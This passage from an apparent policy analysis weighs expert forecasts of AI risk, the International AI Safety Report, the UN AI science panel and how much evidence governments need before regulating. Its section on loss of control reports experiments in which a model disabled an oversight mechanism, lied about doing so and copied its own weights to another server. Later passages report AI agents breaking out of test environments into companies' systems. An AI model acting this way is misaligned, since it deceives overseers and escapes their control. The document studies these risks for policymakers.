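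They also warn that the percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, which nobody can check for catastrophes that have not happened. The percentages are also averages, so a few high answers can raise them a lot. If nine experts say 5% and one says 95%, the average is 14%. This matters because the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than other experts.

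Saeri and colleagues do not always follow their own warning. They argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cite American guidelines for dams. A survey average is not based on failure records or a physical model. It can support a case for investigating a risk, but it can't show that the risk exceeds a limit set for dams.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

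The scale puts a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion at the bottom of the same level, which implies a value of $100,000 per life. American agencies commonly value a life at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". They accept that the kinds of harm may not match, and say that permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

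The $100 billion threshold is also low for a five-year total, since losses of $20 billion a year would reach it. At least one expert seems to have worked this way, describing $20 billion as the catastrophic level in a comment on false information and arguing that scams worldwide cost far more. For comparison, victims in the United States reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. An expert could therefore give false information a high chance of "catastrophe" because of ordinary fraud, while another expert rating weapons was thinking of a pandemic. When a legislator compares the two percentages, one may refer to many small thefts and the other to a million deaths.

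Such thresholds can be arbitrary. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines a major harm event as one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. That is $2 billion per death, 20,000 times as much as in the Delphi study. Neither group of researchers claims that the two harms are equally bad, but a reader who sees only the headline percentage won't know whether the experts were thinking of deaths or financial damage. Separate rankings for deaths, money and political harm would avoid this problem, though a minister would then have to decide how to weigh them.

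### Forecasting panels and their record

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks specialists for probabilities, but it adds superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade one another.

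The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12% (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*). Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 people, in which a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. In the example of the million deaths, the disaster would rank far above the certain 5,000 deaths using the worried group's figure, and well below them using the sceptics' figure.

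By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

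The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology and overestimated its progress. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat the rule that extended current trends.

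The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about risks by the end of the century. The specialists' better record on AI progress is a reason to take their view of future capabilities seriously, but it doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

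The institute now regularly surveys AI specialists, superforecasters and the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026, the median specialist gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a major harm event, as defined above, by the end of 2050. If such an event happens, both specialists and superforecasters see a one in four chance that it comes by 2031. Together, the specialists' figures imply about a 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher chance, 21.5%, of a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone. The thresholds explain part of the difference, because the Delphi study counts political harm and losses that build up over several years, while the institute asked about a single event.

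The 2026 panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the specialists' medians. The gap between the rows is probably more useful to a government than any single figure, because it shows that the specialists think the danger depends heavily on the speed of progress. Governments therefore have a reason to monitor that speed.

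Small differences in wording can change what a forecast means. The institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, originally claimed that the average expert saw a 23% chance of something close to rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest to reality. An expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose it without believing it has a 23% chance of happening. The institute corrected the text after readers objected.

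### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They see only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but there are no past cases of AI wiping out humanity, or of anything much like it. The second is to use a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they estimate how often large asteroids hit from thousands of small impacts they have observed. No such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment, and the judgments in the tournament differed by a factor of 100 or more.

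Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's track record reveals almost nothing about how well they judge very rare events, so it gives little reason to trust an unexplained estimate of such a risk. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so she overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Events this unlikely make up so little of an ordinary record that her score barely suffers. A judge would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

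They also give reasons to expect overestimates. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also penalize forecasters far more for dismissing an event that happens than for overestimating one that doesn't. Their political objection is that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they do. A company that is no longer allowed to publish its model can reasonably ask why, and a figure that nobody can justify doesn't adequately explain the restriction.

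*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends probabilities as a supplement to scenarios and written predictions. It argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a good argument for forecasting AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but a weaker one for forecasting extinction, since the tournament's results so far show no link between accuracy and long-term views.

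Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledged that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about such risks, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term indicators are hard to find. They proposed also testing forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments. This gives quick feedback, but forecasters who share a mistake can still predict one another's answers very well.

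A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a better objection. The essay claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. The reader asked how they can be confident about this if nobody can estimate that risk reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader wanted the same policies to work if the risk is high, which seems a fair addition.

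Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for extinction and weaker for many of the harms in the Delphi study, such as fraud and cyberattacks, where experts have plenty of past cases to work from. They dismiss surveys that publish only averages, but Saeri and colleagues also published the experts' reasons, which a committee can question.

A committee can also use a probability without treating it as exact. In the example of the million deaths, it can calculate that the ranking changes at a probability of 0.5%, then check whether the evidence clearly puts the disaster above or below that threshold. If serious estimates fall on both sides, as they do for extinction, the committee should not let the probability decide the ranking.

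### Tractability and irreversibility

Multiplying likelihood by severity shows how large a risk is, but not how much a government can do about it. Suppose an unlikely disaster has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, and a certain harm has a toll of 5,000. If £100 million could reduce the first toll by 1% or the second by 20%, spending it on the disaster would save 100 lives on average, while spending it on the smaller risk would save 1,000.

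Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts how tractable each risk was or what the mitigations would cost. The difference between their two scenarios is not a clear measure of tractability. Mitigations cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by about ten percentage points, but a risk that starts at 17% has more room to fall than one that starts at 8%, and the researchers can't separate this effect from a belief that the measures would work. A risk that nobody knows how to reduce may still deserve attention, but research or limits on deployment may be a better response than a safety standard.

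Irreversibility is another reason not to rank risks by expected toll alone. If an AI system wrongly cuts off welfare payments, a government can switch it off and repay people, although some will have suffered in the meantime. It can't recall an engineered virus that has started to spread, or a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded. When a harm is reversible, a government can try a rule, watch what happens and correct it. The Delphi scale mentions irreversible damage to habitats, but most of its categories measure only the size of the harm, so two risks can get the same score even if only one is reversible.

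### Who bears the harm and who should prevent it

A total also doesn't show who is harmed. One of the Delphi experts gave the example of formulas for estimating kidney function. Some of these formulas overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant. The expert suggested that this causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year, far below the threshold for catastrophe. But the health system already serves these patients badly, so a government may want to act on this harm sooner than on an equally large one spread over the whole population.

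Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. For nearly all the risks, the experts gave the highest vulnerability ratings, typically 4 or 5, to users of AI and to people affected by its decisions, such as someone whose loan application an AI system rejects. They gave the affected people only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it, including regulators, mostly got 4 or 5 for responsibility. The experts rated companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable and gave them comparatively low ratings for responsibility. Of 14 sectors, they considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

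Saeri and colleagues see an incentive problem in these ratings. A developer that delays a model to make it safer pays for the delay, while others get most of the benefit. In aviation and medicine, binding standards and liability make companies bear more of the cost of the harm they cause, but for AI such rules are new or missing.

The experts agreed most about who was extremely vulnerable and much less about the middle of the scale. Better evidence could settle some of that disagreement, because exposure to a risk is largely a matter of fact, but responsibility is mostly a question of values. One expert compared a general-purpose model to a knife and argued that if the law blames manufacturers for stabbings, they will end up making blunt knives. Another thought the companies that build AI into their products were mainly responsible for protecting privacy, because they decide what data to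 collect and how long to keep it. Legislators can use the survey to see which arguments experts find persuasive, but choosing whom to regulate is still a political decision.

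## Summarising the evidence for governments: the International AI Safety Report

A minister deciding on a law can't read 74 taxonomies, a laboratory trial, nine models of cybercrime and a survey of 272 experts. The best-known attempt to condense this work for governments is the *International AI Safety Report*. Its second edition is 220 pages long, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview with the report's chair. Most ministers will probably read only the summary at the front, or an official's note about it, so small changes in the summary's wording can matter a great deal.

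### How the report is made

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned it, and AISI houses the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full edition came out in January 2025, before the Paris summit, according to *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, a web page of the British science ministry, DSIT. The second followed on 3 February 2026, shortly before the summit in India.

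A team of more than 30 people writes the text under Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of prominent researchers called Senior Advisers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The industry reviewers of the 2026 edition came from 18 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues write that comments are adopted "where appropriate", so no government or company can veto a sentence.

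Bengio has final responsibility for the report, but under its disclaimer the text does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor or government. A chair can be responsible for summarising the evidence fairly without agreeing with every study in the summary.

The published list of nominating bodies has 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. China is on the list, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is not. American research is still well represented, because several of the writers work at American universities.

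The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. It therefore does not include the results of the Active Site laboratory trial, and mentions only that the Frontier Model Forum had helped fund an uplift study and had not yet reported the results.

The International AI Safety Report is not allowed to recommend specific policies. Each chapter on a risk ends with the difficulties that policymakers face, such as the danger that limits on hacking tools will also hamper the people who defend networks. These descriptions sometimes come close to advice. In the cyberattack chapter, the report states that policymakers "must therefore strike a careful balance", and then lists rapid response, support for open research and safeguards against the spread of attack tools. This is advice, but it is too general to help a legislator choose between two bills.

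### Four risks and the evidence for them

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is uneven. Some risks have caused documented harm, while the case for others depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Four chapters show these differences most clearly.

| Risk | Main support | A confident statement | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Field data, mostly from companies, plus competitions and benchmarks | There is "strong evidence" that criminals and state-backed groups use AI | Whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall |
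| Biological weapons | Experiments, including knowledge tests and uplift studies | AI systems "match or exceed" experts on many benchmarks | How much this increases the actual risk |
| Loss of control | Theory, plus laboratory experiments on single behaviours | Current systems show "early signs" of the relevant abilities | How likely it is, and whether it is plausible at all |
| Labour market | Field data on jobs and pay, plus economic theory about the future | AI use has spread rapidly but unevenly | Whether more capable systems will reduce employment and wages |

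The International AI Safety Report assesses AI's role in several types of cyberattack separately. According to the report, AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, because it is capable of the task and several sources describe many attackers using it. AI's contribution to the theft of data and passwords "appears to be limited". One security company recorded a 92.7% increase in the data taken by ten major ransomware families, but that figure alone doesn't show that AI was responsible. Better detection can also make attacks appear more common.

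An asterisk on a reference number in the report marks a source mainly from industry. Of the 14 sources quoted in this comparison of attacks, 11 have one. Security companies see attacks that academics never hear about, but they also sell protection against them. The asterisk is a useful warning, but ministers who read only the executive summary won't see it.

**Biological weapons.** The International AI Safety Report calls the evidence on uplift "mixed". Its main example of uplift is Anthropic's test in which people wrote a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. The report describes this as a "real-world" study, apparently because it measured people instead of testing a model alone, but a reader could easily assume that the participants had done laboratory work.

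The International AI Safety Report also explains why better evidence is hard to get. A realistic test could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers use harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also keep much information about state weapons programmes secret. The lack of proof therefore partly reflects limits on what researchers may test and publish, so it is only weak evidence that the danger is small.

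The International AI Safety Report describes loss of control with words such as "hypothesised" and notes that some experts find the idea implausible while others consider human extinction possible. According to the report, AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity.

The experiments mostly test what models are able to do. In one, researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. Because of that instruction, the result is weak evidence of how the model would behave without it. In the same study, researchers told a model that certain files were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and it copied them to a new server. An escaped system would probably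 have to rent computers from a cloud company, but models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to do so.

The International AI Safety Report states flatly in its executive summary that current systems "lack the capabilities" for loss of control. The next sentence warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If tests can miss capabilities, it would be safer to say that testers have not found the ones needed for loss of control.

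The labour market chapter relies much more on data from outside laboratories. One study found that four months after ChatGPT appeared, writing jobs on a freelance website had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%. Studies covering the whole of Denmark and the United States found no clear link between AI and total employment, but several others found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

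The International AI Safety Report cites an estimate that about 60% of jobs in rich countries are "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could do or assist with some of their tasks, not that 60% of workers will lose their jobs. Most studies measure exposure because data on how workers actually use AI are scarce. The field data are also of little use for predicting the long run, where economists disagree mainly about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

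### What changes in the summary

The International AI Safety Report makes some claims stronger when it shortens them. According to the executive summary, an AI agent in a competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". In the full chapter, the 77% refers to flaws the organisers had deliberately added. The agent also found some accidental flaws, but nobody can calculate what share because the total is unknown.

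The employment finding changes similarly. The chapter describes studies that found "no discernible relationship" between AI and overall employment, while the summary states that early evidence "shows no effect". The summary's wording rules out an effect too small to appear in national statistics, which the chapter's wording allows.

The report and its press release (International AI Safety Report, 2026) can also give readers different impressions of how capable AI is. The report says agents can "reliably complete" some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, while the press release says they can complete some tasks that take multiple hours. Both can be true, because a system that usually succeeds at short tasks may sometimes succeed at much longer ones. But an official deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised needs to know how often it fails.

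An official could avoid most of these mistakes by checking any number or unqualified denial in the summary against the chapter it comes from before using it in a speech or a bill.

### A narrower second edition

The 2026 edition focuses on frontier, or "emerging", risks and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The obvious objection is that this favours some victims over others, because someone unfairly rejected by a hiring program has already been harmed, while loss of control is still largely hypothetical. Bengio and colleagues reply that a careful summary is most useful where scientific understanding is thinnest, and that other bodies cover the broader effects.

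That division of work is reasonable, but the boundary is not very clear. The report keeps forged intimate images, although the "nudify" apps that produce them probably don't need the most advanced models. It also keeps the labour market, where much of the harm would come from ordinary companies adopting AI. If widespread use of AI justifies including job losses, it could also justify including discrimination. The selection therefore depends partly on a judgment about which subjects most need covering in this report.

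The report has no separate section on concentration of power, although India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists it in his foreword among the impacts that the report reviews. Bengio told Transformer that the use of AI to protect monopolies or gain power over political opponents gets less attention than it deserves.

The new edition also has more material about the future, including four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress, and forecasts of AI capabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute helped to produce. According to the summary, progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A minister can check whether a proposed law would work in each case, even though she can't tell which to expect. For example, a rule that names a particular test might work if progress stalls but become useless within a year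 if it accelerates. The forecasts need more caution, because the institute's earlier panels underestimated AI progress.

### Keeping a yearly report up to date

The report's writers have argued that AI is advancing "far too fast for a single annual report", as Transformer notes. They therefore added two shorter Key Updates in 2025. The October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the November update covered safeguards and risk management. No further update or third edition appears to have come out by early October 2026, when the newest evidence in the February edition was at least ten months old.

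Some parts of the report go out of date much faster than others, especially statements about what AI "cannot yet" do. The statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack described the situation in 2025, and AI agents have since broken into companies' systems during tests. The explanation of why security companies' reports can't prove that AI caused more attacks is still correct.

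More frequent updates would help, but they leave less time for review. A short update on one subject is probably a better compromise than rewriting the whole report, as long as the writers also correct the older statements it replaces. Otherwise an official who finds only the February edition won't know anything has changed.

### The climate comparison

People often compare the safety report with the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has summarised climate science for governments since 1988. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but government delegates approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line. The delegates can't easily dismiss a summary they have approved, but they can also weaken it before approving it. In 2014 they removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some governments feared would affect climate negotiations.

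Government approval would give the AI report more political weight, but governments would then have to agree on sentences about their own companies, weapons programmes and laws. Without needing that approval, Bengio's team can publish a finding that a government dislikes, though the government can then ignore it.

The IPCC's assessments are also slow. Its sixth cycle lasted from 2015 to 2023, and a report on AI that took that long would describe obsolete systems. Government approval is only part of the reason, because most of the time goes into planning, writing and reviewing several long reports.

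The AI report could more easily borrow the IPCC's confidence terms. IPCC authors use "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. They also rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far the experts agree. The International AI Safety Report uses "likely" and "very likely" about cyberattacks without attaching numbers, so one reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 85%.

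A rough version for AI might give high confidence to the claim that criminals use AI, because many sources agree, and low confidence to any estimate of how much extra damage they cause. Loss of control would need more than one term, because there is good experimental evidence that models can deceive testers but little agreement on whether this could lead to a catastrophe. Giving a probability for the catastrophe would suggest more knowledge than anyone has, and the IPCC also avoids probability terms where the evidence can't support them.

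### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a broader remit. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's size at 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest. The panel must produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It may not cover military AI, one of the uses that governments worry about most.

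More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. In March 2026 the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, so in this respect the panel is closer to the safety report than to the IPCC.

Governments had adopted the rules by consensus, but they did not all accept the members. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" and objected to how the UN had chosen its members. The charge of overreach seems weak, since the panel can't make rules. The complaint about selection is harder to dismiss,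 because the Secretary-General picked the 40 nominees from thousands of applicants and outsiders can't easily check why he preferred one scientist to another.

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. The *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, including the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, and child safety. It also describes benefits of AI, such as earlier detection of breast cancer. The panel calls the report a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

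The UN report therefore covers several subjects that the safety report dropped, but only briefly. Its main text ends on page 46, and its section on security, systems and the environment is about three pages long. The safety report has about seven pages on cyberattacks alone. A legislator working on discrimination or data centres will still need more specialised sources.

At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). He is not a member of the panel and is free to give such advice, but a listener could easily mistake it for one of the panel's findings. Bengio said that science can't guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). His statement doesn't show that the harm is likely, just as the developers'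 statements that they could not rule out biological uplift don't show that uplift is likely.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), shows that a scientific body can respond to an event fairly quickly. One drawback of this speed is that the panel released the brief in an unedited version.

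The brief also defines loss of control more broadly than the safety report does, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The safety report adds that regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that ignores its instructions for a weekend before engineers shut it down could meet the brief's definition but not the safety report's. A reader of both documents could therefore conclude that loss of control had gone from hypothetical to real within months, even though part of the change came from the definition.

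The two bodies are not fully independent of each other either. Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the report's Senior Advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the panel. Both bodies' reports describe the same evidence dilemma. If the reports agree on a point, a government should check whether they used different studies before treating the agreement as two separate confirmations.

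### A chair who also campaigns

Bengio publicly supports international rules for AI and founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI systems. Critics can reasonably ask whether someone who wants governments to act should have the final word on how strong the case for action is.

He tries to keep his roles as researcher and chair of the report separate. In an interview with Transformer before the report's launch, he was speaking as a researcher when he said that an international agreement was in countries' "rational interest". But in the same interview he said that slow progress on safeguards "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", and few readers will keep track of which role he was speaking in.

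The chapter on loss of control raises a more specific conflict of interest. Among the possible remedies, it describes AI systems that make predictions without pursuing goals of their own, and that could act as a check on less trustworthy agents. LawZero is working on this approach. The chapter presents it as one of several research directions and doesn't claim that it works, so the passage is not obviously unfair, but it would be better if it disclosed the connection.

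The contributors disagree with one another, which is the best reply to the charge of bias. Arvind Narayanan, who argues that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for policy, is a Senior Adviser, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to have modest economic effects, is also an adviser. The companies that would have to obey new rules could also comment on the draft.

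These people can object, but they can't overrule the chair. Readers could judge how much difference the objections made if the team published the reviewers' comments with its replies, as the IPCC does. Most researchers who know the subject well have an opinion about regulation, so it would be difficult to replace Bengio with someone who had none. Appointing a co-chair with different views would be a more practical safeguard.

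### Have governments used the report?

The clearest documented uses of the International AI Safety Report are in advisory papers. In 2025, researchers at a conference backed by Singapore's government built on it to draw up a list of priorities for AI safety research. Experts whom California's governor had asked for advice on frontier AI also cited the safety report in their own report that year. These examples show that the safety report reaches people who advise governments, but not that it changed a law.

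The other evidence of the report's influence consists mostly of hopes and endorsements. According to the press release for the 2026 edition, issued before the India summit, the findings "will inform discussions" there. Ministers from Britain and India praised the report's usefulness in their forewords, but neither named a decision that their government had made because of it. Bengio did not expect a treaty from the summit, although he told Transformer that such meetings help countries to coordinate informally.

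The report can also influence legislation without being cited. An official might, for example, read the chapter on cyberattacks and change a draft bill. To detect this, researchers would have to interview the people who wrote the bill or compare drafts from before and after the report appeared. Without such work, the number of countries that nominated advisers measures interest in the report but is weak evidence of what governments did after reading it.

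## Deciding how much evidence is needed before regulating

Governments face an evidence dilemma because they rarely have enough evidence about an AI risk to be sure that they need a law against it. A government that legislates early may burden companies for nothing or, as Bengio and colleagues warn, entrench measures that don't work. One that waits may learn that the danger was real only after people have suffered. The previous edition of Bengio and colleagues' report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), adds that if AI capabilities suddenly leap ahead, waiting could make a risk impossible to reduce.

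### When waiting is worth it

The value of waiting to regulate is what a government can expect to gain by deciding later, with better information.

act now if: expected harm prevented − cost of the rule > value of waiting

Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that the AI programs companies use for hiring reject good candidates. If they are right, the programs will do £20 million of damage a year for ten years, or £200 million in total. A rule that makes companies replace the programs would prevent all of it, but would immediately cost companies £60 million, which they could not recover if the government later repealed the rule. A £1 million study would settle the question in a year. These figures are invented.

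Acting now: 0.5 × £200 million − £60 million = £40 million

Waiting a year: 0.5 × (£180 million − £60 million) − £1 million = £59 million

The rule is already worth its cost, but waiting for the study is better by £19 million because there is a 50% chance that the study will save employers £60 million. This figure doesn't show who gains and who loses. Waiting costs job applicants an expected £10 million while employers get the savings, and a minister might reject the delay for that reason.

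Now suppose the danger comes from an AI model that its developer is about to publish for anyone to download. The probability and the costs are the same, but once people have copies, no rule can prevent any of the £200 million loss. Acting now still gains £40 million, while waiting loses the £1 million spent on the study, because its results arrive too late to use.

The government could also order the developer to hold the model back for a year while the study runs. If the delay costs £15 million in lost benefits, the expected gain is £54 million, which is more than the expected gain from imposing the permanent rule immediately.

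0.5 × (£200 million − £60 million) − £1 million − £15 million = £54 million

This advantage disappears if the delay costs more than £29 million, which it might if a foreign competitor gets ahead. Governments can also find it hard to lift a temporary rule.

Whether a rule to prevent a catastrophe is worth its cost depends mostly on how likely the catastrophe is. If the loss would be £10 billion, a £60 million rule that prevents it is worth its cost at any probability above 0.6%. Serious estimates of the probability of extreme AI risks fall both above and below thresholds like this.

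Waiting is useful only if someone will produce the missing evidence. The Active Site laboratory trial produced such evidence on biological misuse, but developers had replaced the models it tested by the time the results came out. If no study is under way, a government that waits a year will face the same decision with the same information.

### Evidence first

The argument for demanding strong evidence became prominent in 2024, during a dispute over SB 1047, a Californian bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The governor vetoed the bill. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before adopting "highly committal policy". They fear that a major law written without a clear understanding of the risk could do more harm than good.

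Bommasani and colleagues give the example of rules that use the amount of computing power spent on training a model to decide whether the model is covered. The EU's AI Act and an American executive order both set such thresholds, and Bommasani and colleagues found no solid evidence for the numbers chosen. A threshold in the wrong place burdens the developers of harmless models and misses dangerous ones. They also want researchers to measure AI's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing technology.

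They still supported more research, greater transparency from developers, and an early warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of actual misuse. They also thought a registry of capable models might help. But they don't define "high" or "highly committal", so an opponent of almost any bill can claim that it fails their test. Transformer noted at the time that many of those calling for evidence-based policy were critics of SB 1047 who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

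A July 2025 article in *Science* by Bommasani and 19 other scholars put more weight on how governments can obtain evidence. Bommasani said in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that policy can speed up research so that a lack of good evidence doesn't paralyse governments. He also acknowledged that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation in other fields. The scholars want outside organisations to test models before release and publish the results, including how much time and access they had. They also want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. Several of them also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025).

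### Precaution against irreversible harm

Yoshua Bengio would put the burden of proof on developers instead. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026) lists three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He proposed requiring developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and again that it is safe to deploy. They would also need a licence and liability insurance, and would have to report all security incidents. He compared these requirements with the rules for medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

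The best reason for this approach is that the first conclusive evidence of some dangers would be the disaster itself, so waiting for that evidence has no value, as in the example of the downloadable model. Developers also know most about their systems and profit from releasing them, while others bear much of the harm, so it seems fair to ask developers for the proof. In an interview reported in The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, Bengio accepted that destroying humanity is an extreme scenario, but pointed out that shutting down a banking system would also be very serious.

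He has supported stricter measures too. In 2025 he signed a call for governments to agree on binding "red lines" by the end of 2026, including a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to Jackson (2025), *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*. He also signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*.

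Nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose model is safe. Tests can miss abilities, and risk models leave out scenarios. A strict licensing body might therefore never approve anything, while a lenient one might accept whatever tests the company chose to run. Bengio told the Security Council that nobody should develop a system that "could cause large-scale harm", but some existing models may already fit that description. He also called the dangers "real and imminent", which goes further than the scientific report he chairs.

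An open letter of 13 October 2026 mostly avoids this problem by asking for something engineers know how to do. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, want developers to initially keep the most advanced models disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight. They also want an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The letter followed several cases in which AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

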